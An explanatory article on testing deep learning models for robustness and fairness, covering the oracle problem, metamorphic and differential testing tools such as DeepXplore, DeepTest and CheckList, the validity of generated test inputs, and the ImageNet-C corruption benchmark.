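# Testing deep learning models for robustness and fairness: natural variation, adversarial inputs and demographic groups

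## How does testing a learned model differ from testing ordinary software?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. For most of the history of computing, people wrote the programs being tested line by line. A deep learning model instead learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Such models now read medical scans, steer cars and transcribe speech, and a branch of software engineering has developed to test them. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 144 papers on the subject, 85% of which had appeared since 2016.

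A deep learning model is a neural network with many layers of simple units called artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. An image classifier takes in the brightness values of a picture's pixels and outputs a score for each possible label ("cat", "dog", "lorry"). Its answer is the label with the highest score. The weights, often millions of them, determine which scores each picture gets.

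Training sets the model's weights, starting from arbitrary values. A learning program feeds in a picture that people have already labelled, measures how far the model's scores are from the right label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with a very large number of labelled pictures, called the training data. Developers hold back other labelled examples, the test data, to estimate how well the finished model will do on new inputs. *Testing machine learning based systems* (Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2020) also describes a validation set, which developers use along the way for choices such as when to stop training.

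Giray (2020) explains in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* that in ordinary software, the computer produces an output from an input and a program that an engineer supplies. In machine learning, the engineer instead supplies inputs and their matching outputs, from which the computer produces the program.

### With and without a specification

A specification states what a program must do, precisely enough to determine whether a given output is right. The specification for a function that sorts numbers fits in one sentence: the output must contain exactly the numbers in the input, ordered from smallest to largest. Given 3, 1, 2, the function must return 1, 2, 3. If it sorts even one list in a million incorrectly, it has a bug.

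An image classifier has no exact specification to test against. "Return 'cat' if the picture shows a cat" doesn't define which arrangements of pixels count as a cat, and if anyone could write that definition, there would be little reason to train a model. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, illustrates the consequence for testing with a model that detects cancer in scans. Writing one test per patient and requiring every test to pass, as programmers do for ordinary functions, would be pointless because everyone expects the model to get some patients wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time might be pretty good. Developers want to know how often it errs and on which patients.

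The difference is partly one of degree. Kästner grants that complete formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and no tester can try every possible list on a sorting function. The real difference is in the attitude to a wrong answer. In ordinary software, a wrong answer is a bug even when the developers decide that fixing it is not worth the money.

Writers disagree about whether randomness is part of the difference. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, treat it as central because the same input can produce different outputs in consecutive runs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) likewise lists deterministic behaviour among the assumptions of ordinary testing that machine learning breaks. Kästner argues instead that most trained models return the same output every time for the same input, and that running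 the cancer model on one scan a hundred times does not help find the right diagnosis.

Kästner seems to be right about classifiers. Randomness does complicate testing elsewhere, because training a network twice on the same data can give two models that behave differently, and many language models generate words partly at random. But even without any randomness, someone testing a cancer model would still have no rule for checking an answer.

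### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test's output is right or wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and sort oracles by where their information comes from. A specified oracle checks outputs against a formal specification. A derived oracle uses another available source, such as the previous version of the program. An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the program's purpose because it detects failures such as crashes, which are wrong in almost any program. When none of these works, a person has to judge the output.

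The specification of a sorting function works as an oracle for any list, including randomly generated ones, so a tester can run millions of tests overnight. A computer can generate a million new pictures to test an image classifier just as easily, but somebody then has to label them.

The difficulty is older than deep learning. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, those for which no oracle exists or for which finding the right output takes too much effort. The standard case is a program that computes an unknown quantity. As Weyuker and Martin Davis had remarked, nobody would need to write it if the answer were known. One remedy from this early work is the pseudo-oracle, a second program that other people write to the same specification. The tester compares the outputs of the two programs. If they differ, at least one program is wrong, but the tester learns less when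 they match, because separate programmers can make the same mistake.

Image classifiers are slightly odd members of this class. Anyone can tell at a glance whether "cat" is right for most photographs, so the obstacle is the cost of labels. Zhang and colleagues report that companies typically buy them from outside firms, which can be expensive. In other domains the obstacle is more like the one Weyuker described, because the right answer is hard or impossible to determine. Judging a scan takes a radiologist, and two radiologists may differ. If a bank turns an applicant down, nobody will ever find out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

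Language models now offer a cheaper way to judge outputs. However, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on using them to write oracles or serve as oracles, notes that a check written by a language model may rest on a real specification or only on the model's guess, and the two can look identical. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) still describes the expected output as unknown for most inputs. Testers often work around this with metamorphic relations, which are rules for how outputs should relate when a tester changes an input in a known way. For example, a slightly brighter photograph should keep its label, whatever that label is.

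### Seven differences

The table lists seven differences that Zhang and colleagues identify between testing ordinary software and testing machine learning, with an example of each. The "framework" in the first row is the software library that runs the training computations.

| | Ordinary software | Learned model | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where bugs lie | Code | Data, learning program or framework | A labelling team tags wolves as dogs. Every line of code is right and the model is wrong. |
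| Behaviour under test | Usually fixed | Changes as the training data change | A spam filter passes its tests in March and blocks a bank's letters after retraining in April. |
| Test input | Input data | Input data, a training set or even a program | To check a learning program, a tester trains a model on ten toy examples. |
| Test oracle | Developers state the expected output | Developers and labelling companies supply labels | Radiologists mark the tumours in 5,000 scans. |
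| Test adequacy (how thoroughly the tests have examined the program) | Established measures, such as the share of code lines that the tests run | No settled measure | A single photograph runs nearly every line of a classifier's code. |
| False alarms | Rare | Common | A test reports an error on a picture too blurred for anyone to label. |
| Who tests | Developers | Data scientists and algorithm designers as well | A data scientist traces errors to training photographs that all come from one city. |

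The false alarms arise because the oracles are weak. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. An unsound oracle misses errors, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. The rule "blurring must not change the label" has both defects. It raises a false alarm when a model changes its label for an image too blurred for anyone to recognize, and it misses the error when a model labels a cat "dog" both before and after blurring.

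The last row reflects a difference in how machine-learning researchers and software testers use the word "testing". Marijan and Gotlieb observe that for machine-learning researchers, it means measuring a model's accuracy on held-out data while they build the model. Software testers use the word more broadly, to mean examining how a whole system behaves on a range of qualities, including accuracy.

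Zhang and colleagues define a machine-learning bug as any flaw that keeps a system from meeting its required conditions. The flaw can be in the data, the learning program or the framework. Kästner gives an example where it is only in the data. Medical scans often include the scanner's identity number. Hospitals use mobile scanners for patients too sick to move, so scans from those machines show cancer more often, and some models came to rely on the number instead of the tissue. Kästner nonetheless advises against the phrase "model bug" because it encourages people to treat each wrong prediction as a defect. This advice is compatible with the definition if someone has specified the required conditions.

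### A failed test case and a failed requirement

A test case checks a program's output for one input, while a requirement is a condition that the whole program must meet. The two are easy to confuse for a sorting function, because the requirement covers every list and a single failed case shows that the function doesn't meet it.

Suppose a classifier is required to label at least 95% of users' pictures correctly, and a tester tries it on 1,000 pictures. If it gets 40 wrong, 40 test cases have failed, but the sample gives no evidence that the model misses the requirement. If it gets 80 wrong, the sample is evidence that it does, even though 920 cases passed. The same model may also have to meet a stricter requirement, for instance that brightening a picture of a stop sign by up to 5% must never change its label. One failed case is enough to show that the model violates this requirement, as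 it would be for the sorting function.

Similarly, a model's wrong prediction does not always cause the system around it to fail. If a self-driving car's pedestrian detector makes a wrong prediction, the car may still avoid a failure if other components detect the uncertainty and apply the brakes. Riccio and colleagues say the main goal of testing such a system is to find the wrong predictions that do cause it to fail.

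### Correctness as a probability

A requirement about a rate needs a definition of the rate. Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of a model h as

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x from D

Here D is the distribution of future inputs, or how often each kind of input will occur in use. The model's label for an input x is h(x), and the true label is c(x). Correctness is the chance that the model labels the next input correctly.

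Testers don't have the model's future inputs, so they estimate its correctness as the share of m labelled test inputs that it gets right. If those inputs are a fair sample from D and the developers kept them out of training, the estimate is decent and testers can calculate its margin of error. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 test inputs right, its true correctness is roughly 93.5% to 96.5%, with 95% confidence.

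Both conditions are easy to violate. Kästner demonstrates a violation of the first with 200 rows of random numbers in 10,000 columns, where each row is randomly given one of two labels. There is nothing to learn, so no model can be expected to beat 50% accuracy on new rows. But if the developer picks the 25 most promising columns before setting the test rows aside, information about the test labels leaks into training, and the measured accuracy is 76%. The test data may also not be a fair sample. A cancer model that does well on scans from one hospital may do much worse at another with different patients and machines. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

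Even a faithful estimate of a model's average accuracy can hide poor performance on some kinds of input. Suppose a classifier for a car's camera labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 95%. If 300 of the images show fog and the model labels 120 of those correctly, its accuracy is 40% in fog and nearly 97% on the other 9,700 images. Errors on a group that makes up 3% of the test data can lower the overall accuracy by at most three percentage points.

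Averaging also hides poor results for a group of people. Kästner cites a voice assistant that misidentified 35% more words from Black speakers. If a test set contains few recordings of Black speakers, these errors barely change the overall accuracy. High accuracy can even hide total failure. If one patient in 2,000 has cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time but misses every case.

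An average test score also fails to show how a model handles adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered on purpose, within stated limits, to make the model fail. Such inputs hardly ever arise by chance, so an ordinary test set contains almost none. Marijan and Gotlieb cite a reading comprehension experiment in which inserting adversarial sentences into a standard set of passages cut the score from 75% to 36%.

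### Average, worst case and difference

Overall accuracy does not show how well a model performs on average when inputs change in ways that ordinary use produces, such as fog. It also does not show whether an attacker could make the model fail with some change within stated limits, or whether the model treats some groups of people differently from others.

To test how a model handles ordinary use, testers apply natural perturbations, such as blur, rain or typing errors, and measure accuracy again. Testing against attacks requires a threat model, so testers first specify what an attacker knows and which changes are allowed, then search for an allowed change that makes the model fail. Average accuracy across those changes is not relevant, because an attacker will use whichever one works.

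How far an average and a worst case can part is clear from a distinction that Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sets out. Fix an input x and a radius γ, a limit on how far a changed version x′ may lie from x. The worst-case question is whether any x′ within the radius gets a different output from the model f. The probabilistic question supposes that the changes occur at random, with stated frequencies, and asks how often the output stays the same:

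PR(x, γ) = Pr[f(x′) = f(x)], for random x′ within γ of x

If one in a million small changes to an input flips the model's output, its probabilistic robustness at that input is 99.9999%, but it fails the worst-case test. The probability is the useful figure for a camera with random sensor noise, while the worst case matters for a face-recognition lock, because a burglar with time to study the lock could find the one bad change. Zhao argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary where nobody is attacking, because keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold is enough. That seems right for small random noise, the subject of most of the research in Zhao's review. Fog is a harder case because it can alter nearly every pixel, which can put the foggy image far outside any small radius around the original.

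For a worst-case property such as robustness, one successful attack proves that the model is not robust at that input, but a failed attack leaves open whether a better one would succeed, as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) states in its table of definitions. Estimating an average from a random sample doesn't have this asymmetry, because the estimate can err in either direction and statistics can bound the error.

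Fairness tests examine how a model's behavior varies with a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability for which unequal treatment is a concern. A tester may compare a statistic such as the error rate across groups, or compare the outputs for two individuals who are alike in every relevant respect. Both methods look for differences, and a model can perform badly without showing any. For example, a model that is wrong for 30% of women and 30% of men has equal error rates. Researchers disagree about which differences should count, and Zhang and colleagues found many definitions of fairness in the literature but no firm consensus.

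### What "robust" leaves open

For robustness, Zhang and colleagues do offer a general definition:

r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

S is the machine-learning system, δ(S) is the same system after a perturbation of its data, learning program or framework, and E is correctness as before. If a classifier is right on 95% of clear images and 80% of foggy ones, r is 15 percentage points. Read literally, r measures fragility, so a larger r means a less robust system. It should be reported alongside accuracy, because a classifier that is right 40% of the time in any weather has an r of zero.

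The formula does not specify δ, so a tester has to decide which changes to apply, how strong to make them, and whether to average over them or take the worst. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems (2021)* states that the results of a robustness analysis "strictly depend on the definitions of 'small' and 'perturbation'". A classifier might lose two points of accuracy under light blur, averaged over all images, and sixty under the most damaging change to each image that an attacker can find, and both figures would satisfy the definition.

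Testers must also choose what to compare the new output with. Zhang and colleagues call a model locally robust at an input x if it gives every x′ within a set distance the same label it gives x. The definition of adversarial robustness in *Get Global Guarantees* also requires that label to be correct. A model that labels a photograph of a cat "dog", and still does so after any change to the pixels within the set distance, is robust at that photograph under the first definition but not the second.

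## How can a test find errors without knowing the right answer?

A tester who doesn't know the right output for an input may still know how two outputs should relate. Suppose a program that computes sines returns 0.52 for 31 degrees. Few people could say offhand whether that is right, but negating an angle always negates its sine, so the program should return −0.52 for −31 degrees. If it returns −0.47, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and the tester has found a bug without knowing the correct sine of either angle.

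This is metamorphic testing, and the sine rule is its metamorphic relation. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applied the method to self-driving software, writes such a relation as

p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)), for every input i

Here p is the program, f_I is the change the tester makes to the input, and f_O is the change that should follow in the output. For the sine program, both f_I and f_O flip the sign. For an image classifier, f_O usually does nothing, because the label should stay the same.

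Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, give an example in which the output should change. If a tester mirrors a picture left to right, an object detector should report the same objects, but the boxes it draws around them should move to the mirrored positions. A relation can also be an inequality. If the tester pastes an extra object into an empty part of the picture, the detector should find more objects. In their example of a violation, a classifier from the public model collection of PyTorch, a deep learning framework, labels a photograph of a white shark correctly but labels the mirror image "washbasin".

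The same formula covers natural variation, attacks and fairness. To test robustness to natural variation, a tester brightens a photograph of a bend in the road and requires the model to return the same steering angle. To test robustness to attacks, the tester lets f_I range over a set of changes, such as every way of altering a stop sign's image by at most 2% in each pixel's brightness. The model must return the same label for all of the altered images, so the tester searches for one that gets a different label. To test fairness, the tester changes only "female" to "male" on a loan form and requires the same decision, although the altered form may not describe a realistic applicant.

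None of these tests requires anyone to work out the correct steering angle or decide whether the applicant deserves the loan, so a tester can run them on thousands of unlabelled inputs.

### Asking several models the same question

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several models built for the same task and looks for disagreement. This is the old idea of the pseudo-oracle, applied to trained models instead of separately written programs. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) brought differential testing to deep learning in *DeepXplore*, with a tool that actively searches for disagreements.

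DeepXplore starts from an unlabelled input, the seed, on which all the models agree. Say that two models both label a photograph "car". The tool picks one of them at random, model j, and alters the photograph step by step so as to raise

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c], with the sum over every model k except j

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that model k assigns to the original label c, here "car", when it receives the image x. The sum rewards images that the other models still label "car", and the subtracted term rewards images that model j does not. The number λ₁ sets the balance between the two. (A further term, left out here, steers the search towards neurons that earlier tests did not activate.)

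Suppose λ₁ is 1 and the two models start with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 for "car", which makes the objective 0.05. The tool calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would change the objective, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. After a few steps, the probabilities might be 0.91 and 0.40, which makes the objective 0.51. If model j now gives "face" a probability of 0.60, the models disagree and the search stops.

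Unrestricted changes would soon produce meaningless pixel patterns, so Pei and colleagues limited what the tool could alter. Under the lighting rule, it could only brighten or darken the whole image evenly. Other rules let it cover part of the image with one small rectangle, as if something blocked the camera, or with several tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. In one case, a driving model steered left when given a photograph of a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker copy.

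The evaluation covered fifteen models, three for each of five datasets, with 2,000 seeds per run. Using only the lighting rule, the tool found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each of three classifiers of everyday photographs. For models that read handwritten digits, the count ranged from 827 to 1,968. Finding each disagreement took about a second on average on a laptop.

These are counts of disagreements, and as Ahuja and colleagues point out, differential testing cannot determine which model is wrong. Pei and colleagues used a majority vote to label inputs for retraining, but two models that disagree have no majority, and a majority can be wrong.

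The method also requires models that differ enough to disagree on some inputs. When Pei and colleagues compared a digit classifier with a copy whose training data differed by one example out of 60,000, the tool found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. When 10,000 examples differed, it found one after about 257 steps on average. A team that can compare its model only with last month's version may therefore find few errors this way.

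Like a pseudo-oracle, the method misses any mistake that all the models share. Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes unlikely because developers mostly build and train their models independently. That seems optimistic, because the three models in each of their own comparisons learned from the same dataset. Wrong labels in it could cause the same mistake in all three, despite their different architectures.

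### How much deviation to allow

Metamorphic testing needs only one model, but the relation has to specify how closely the outputs for the original and altered inputs must match. This is harder for steering angles than for labels, because a car can take the same bend safely at slightly different angles, while labels either match or don't. *DeepTest* (2017) describes an early attempt to deal with this. The tool altered road photographs in nine ways, including blur, rotation, fog and rain, and checked the steering angles returned by three models from a public self-driving competition.

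The strict relation, under which the angle must not change at all, would have raised a false alarm at every harmless wobble. DeepTest relaxed it to

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

θₜᵢ is the model's angle for the altered version of photograph i, and θ̂ᵢ is the angle that a human driver chose in the original scene. MSE is the model's mean squared error on the unaltered photographs, and λ is a tolerance that the tester sets. The relaxed version is no longer purely metamorphic, since it compares the model with a human label instead of with its own earlier output. It does get many tests out of each label, because the driver's one angle serves for every altered copy of the scene.

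The number of errors the tool reports depends largely on λ. For rain, it reported 6,133 errors across the three models with λ at 1, 741 at 5 and 63 at 10. The main results use 5, which is a generous allowance. One of the models had an MSE of 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so with λ at 5 its angle could be off by almost 14 degrees before the test counted an error.

At that setting, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, including 4,112 from a single model in fog. The researchers checked all the reported errors by hand and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms.

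If a tester rotates a road photograph by 30 degrees, the driver's steering angle may no longer be right for the new picture. To avoid false alarms of this kind, DeepTest counted errors from simple changes such as rotation only if the model's average error under that change stayed close to its error on the originals. It did not apply this filter to fog and rain. If a model handles a harmless change badly on nearly every image, its average error rises and the filter discards the change, along with the evidence of a serious fault.

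### The same idea in text

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied metamorphic relations to language models with a method called CheckList. Much of the work concerned sentiment analysis, in which a model decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in only one direction, if at all. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Both tests ignore shifts of up to 0.1 in the model's probabilities.

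In November 2019 they ran such tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Google's service failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped one place name for another and 34.6% of the tests that added an insult. Amazon's service failed 24.8% of the tests that inserted a random web address or user name.

Some relations require the answer to change. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that classify whether two questions have the same meaning. If the tester replaces "Donald Trump" with "John Green" in only one of the questions, the two questions can no longer be duplicates. BERT labelled 35.1% of these pairs as duplicates and RoBERTa 30.1%, although both models were more accurate than humans on the standard benchmark for the task.

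The team behind Microsoft's service had already tested it heavily, but they also found many new bugs with CheckList. In about five hours, they thought up roughly 30 tests and ran about 20 of them.

### When the change alters the right answer

All these tests assume that the tester knows how the change affects the right answer. Mirroring a picture of a shark doesn't change what it shows, but mirroring a "turn left" sign makes it a "turn right" sign. The size of the change also matters. Ahuja and colleagues trained a model that read 99.26% of handwritten digits correctly, then rotated the test digits. Accuracy fell to 96.23% at a setting of 30 degrees and 57.04% at 90. The model is not to blame for that whole drop, because people also find it hard to read a hastily written 4 or 7 lying on its side.

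Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often the assumption fails. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. A photograph of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, though the classifier will still name an animal. A valid input need not be realistic, since a crudely edited photograph of a dog may look absurd and still be recognizable.

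Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators, programs that create inputs on which a model fails. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly. SinVAD and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, which learns from example images to produce new ones. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and bends the lines. The tasks were to classify handwritten digits, house numbers cut from street photographs, and everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. Each generator started from images of one known class, the digit 5 or a pizza, and produced 100 images for each digit task and 20 for the everyday photographs, which DeepJanus could not handle. Two people from a group of 220 then labelled or rejected each image, and Riccio and Tonella set aside the images on which the two disagreed.

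Two automatic checkers classed 84% of the generated images as valid, but a valid image can show something different from the original. Among the house numbers that people accepted as valid, only 38% on average still showed a 5. For SinVAD the figure was 9%, because it produced convincing house numbers but turned the 5 into another digit, in one case a 1. The generators reported every one of these images as an error because the model no longer answered "5", though in many cases the model may well have been right.

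The generators did much better on photographs, where at least 83% of the valid images from every tool kept their label, and DLFuzz reached 99% on handwritten digits. A tester who counts errors without checking the images therefore cannot tell whether nearly all of the errors are real or hardly any are.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can distort a ranking of tools. It tested four generators on images that a model had labelled correctly, and measured the share of images for which each tool found a version that the model got wrong. The images were handwritten digits, small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) and large photographs (ImageNet). The study also measured how much the new images differed from the originals, using a score designed to approximate human judgement of similarity, on which 0 means no visible difference.

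| Generator | Errors found: digits | Errors found: small pictures | Errors found: large photographs | Visible change: large photographs | Seconds per image: large photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 72.0% | 34.0% | 0.22 | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 90.0% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 743 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 60 |
| SinVAD | 89.0% | 52.3% | 100.0% | 0.94 | 540 |

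SinVAD's perfect score on large photographs is meaningless because its generative model produced invalid images at that size. Some were plain black, so they had no correct label.

Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools that find more errors tend to produce less natural images. This roughly holds for the large photographs but not for the digits, where AdvGAN found the most errors and its images also stayed closest to the originals. The similarity score is also limited, because changing a few pixels can turn a 5 into a 6 while barely changing the image as a whole.

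### Checking the changed inputs

The easiest remedy is an automatic validity check. Both checkers in Riccio and Tonella's study use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It is trained on the same data as the model under test, so it rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly. The checker rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. One of the checkers also needs a set of images chosen to be unlike the training data to set the threshold for rejection.

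The checkers agreed with people 78% of the time on average, but some results were very poor. The digits in the training data all had black backgrounds, and DeepXplore often turned the background grey. People agreed on whether 93 of its digit images were valid, accepting 75 and rejecting 18. One checker rejected 65 of the 75 valid images and accepted all 18 invalid ones. On large photographs, both checkers accepted everything, including incoherent patchworks from SinVAD, because they had learned to rebuild almost any texture. Even a perfect checker of this kind would accept a 5 that had been changed into a flawless 1, because it tests whether the image belongs to the task, not whether the original label is still correct.

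Human raters can check both. Looking at every image is the labour that metamorphic testing was meant to save, but raters can check only the reported errors, as in DeepTest. Raters also disagree with each other. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two raters gave conflicting verdicts on the validity of more than a quarter of the house numbers.

### Changing one feature at a time

Another remedy is to produce better altered images. DeepRoad used a generative model to change the weather in ordinary road scenes. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that its images look better than DeepTest's, but that the generative model has to be trained first.

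Recent image editors, which follow written instructions, remove most of that cost. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, use one to alter a single feature of a scene and leave the rest alone. Their tests start from a requirement with a condition and a consequence, such as: if a vehicle is in the same lane and within 10 metres ahead, the car must not accelerate. An expert lists features that should make no difference, such as the colour of the vehicle in front. The relation is then

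(A(x) ⇒ B(N(x))) ⇒ (A(x′) ⇒ B(N(x′)))

N is the model, x is the original image and x′ is the edited one. A is the condition on the image, B is the consequence for the model's output, and the arrow means "implies". If the model meets the requirement on the original image, it must also meet it on the edited one. The output itself may change. For example, a car can brake a little harder behind a green van without violating the requirement.

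SeFaR begins with broad changes, such as a different vehicle ahead. A second model, which can compare pictures and describe them in words, looks for what the failures have in common, and the next round changes only that feature. For the rule about not accelerating, the search narrowed to colour. The driving model violated the rule in 39.7% of tests when the editor made the vehicle ahead green, compared with 11.3% when it made the vehicle blue and 10.5% when it changed the vehicle to a truck. Mozumder and colleagues also tested a model that finds large rocks in photographs from NASA's Mars rovers. It missed them in 2.4% of the images to which the editor had added a dust storm.

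Overall, 16.3% of their tests revealed a failure, and the condition still held in 93.4% of the edited images. The second figure comes mostly from classifiers that are wrong about 5% of the time. That figure was lowest, at 71.4%, when the editor changed the density of trees in scenes where the car faces a green light. Mozumder and colleagues inspected samples by hand and concluded that the classifiers had been too strict, but they also mention that the green light was not always clearly visible in the original image, in which case it is hard to say what the model should have done.

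The method also depends on the expert's list. A school bus ahead may call for different behaviour from a saloon car, so the type of vehicle matters for only some traffic rules, and no software in SeFaR checks the expert's judgement about when it does.

### Using human sight as the standard

Tests that edit one feature at a time still need a limit on how strong the change can be, because a strong enough change leaves no right answer to preserve. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes requiring a system to recognize an object as long as people still can. Suppose that nearly everyone can identify lorries in photographs until fog cuts the contrast by 70%, and that recognition then falls off quickly. The requirement would cover contrast reductions of up to 70%, so a model's failure at 50% would count as an error, but a failure at 90% would not.

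This gives testers a basis for a limit that they would otherwise choose by intuition, as with DeepTest's λ. It also takes a lot of work, because people have to view many images at many strengths of each change, and testers can't infer the limit for blur or glare from the limit for fog. Corruption benchmarks, which apply such changes in fixed steps of severity, don't by themselves show where human recognition fails.

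The standard works best for tasks that people do well at a glance. For cancer scans, radiologists would have to set the limit. The standard sets no limit for a loan form, because there is no object to recognize. It may also be too low for a system with better sensors than human eyes.

### Consistently wrong models

A model that is consistently wrong can pass an invariance test even if every change preserves the right answer. For example, it may label a cat "dog" both before and after the image is blurred. A sentiment model that calls every text neutral will pass any invariance test, and it will also pass the test with the added insult.

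RoBERTa came close to this in the CheckList experiments. The version for sentiment analysis failed only 2.4% of the tests that swapped one person's name for another, but it mislabelled 81.8% of short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." It was trained on film reviews labelled only as positive or negative, so it rarely answered "neutral".

Ribeiro and colleagues could see this because CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which are simple examples with known answers. These tests need labels, but little manual labelling. A tester can write a template such as "I didn't love the food", list other verbs and nouns to put in it, and generate hundreds of labelled sentences from one decision about the right answer. For images, the tester can label the original photograph, confirm that the model gets it right and only then apply the changes. Any altered copy that keeps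 its meaning but gets a different answer is then a definite error.

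## How is robustness to natural variation tested?

Natural variation means changes in a model's inputs that occur in ordinary use, such as fog, a dirty lens, a new camera or a typing error. Testers can simulate a change by running a program that blurs or darkens labelled images. They can also collect new data under different conditions, such as scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the simulated changes synthetic distribution shifts and the differences in newly collected data natural distribution shifts.

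Simulated variation is easy to produce and can be controlled precisely. For example, a tester can add fog of a chosen strength to any image and keep the original label, provided the object is still recognizable. Collected data are closer to real use, but someone has to gather and label them. They also differ from the training data in many ways at once, so the tester can't tell from a drop in accuracy which difference caused it.

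### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The standard simulated test for image classifiers is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Three of the corruptions add noise, four blur the image, and four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight. The other four digitally alter the contrast, stretch regions, pixelate the image or apply JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, so every image has 75 altered versions. The benchmark's rules discourage developers from training on these corruptions.

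Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, tends to hide more of an object than a change in brightness does. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (A_{1,c} + … + A_{5,c})

E_{s,c} is the model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A_{s,c} is AlexNet's. Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The model's rates add up to 150% and AlexNet's to 300%, so the model's corruption error for fog is 150/300, or 50%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and a lower mCE is better.

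ResNet-50, a widely used network in 2019, had an mCE of 76.7. Its corruption error was 57 for brightness but 89 for glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. On clean images, ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), a much larger improvement than on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative mCE, which replaces each error rate in the formula with its rise above the model's clean error rate. By this measure, ResNet was slightly less robust than AlexNet.

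ImageNet-P, a companion test to ImageNet-C, uses short sequences in which an image tilts, slides or brightens a little from frame to frame. The score measures how often the model's predicted label changes between frames. This is a metamorphic test, so it needs no ground-truth labels.

### Recent scores

Scores on ImageNet-C have improved greatly since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for a large image model from Meta. This appears to be an mCE, which would mean that the model makes about a fifth as many errors on corrupted images as AlexNet did.

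Other well-known models do much worse. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% across the 15 corruptions for CLIP, an OpenAI model that labels a picture by matching it to category names. CLIP's accuracy was 55.0% for brightness and 13.0% for Gaussian noise, the speckle of a photograph taken in poor light. Such figures are hard to compare between papers. The DINOv3 score comes from a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C procedure.

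In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use. Nine kinds of common edit, including JPEG compression and contrast adjustment, changed the embeddings enough that the researchers called the models generally non-robust. The edits also made classifiers that used the embeddings less accurate.

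A good score on ImageNet-C may no longer show that a model can handle unfamiliar distortions. In 2019, models learned from ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, so fog and noise were new to them. Recent models learn from billions of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and compressed pictures in one such collection. They built a replacement benchmark from six distortions that are very rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

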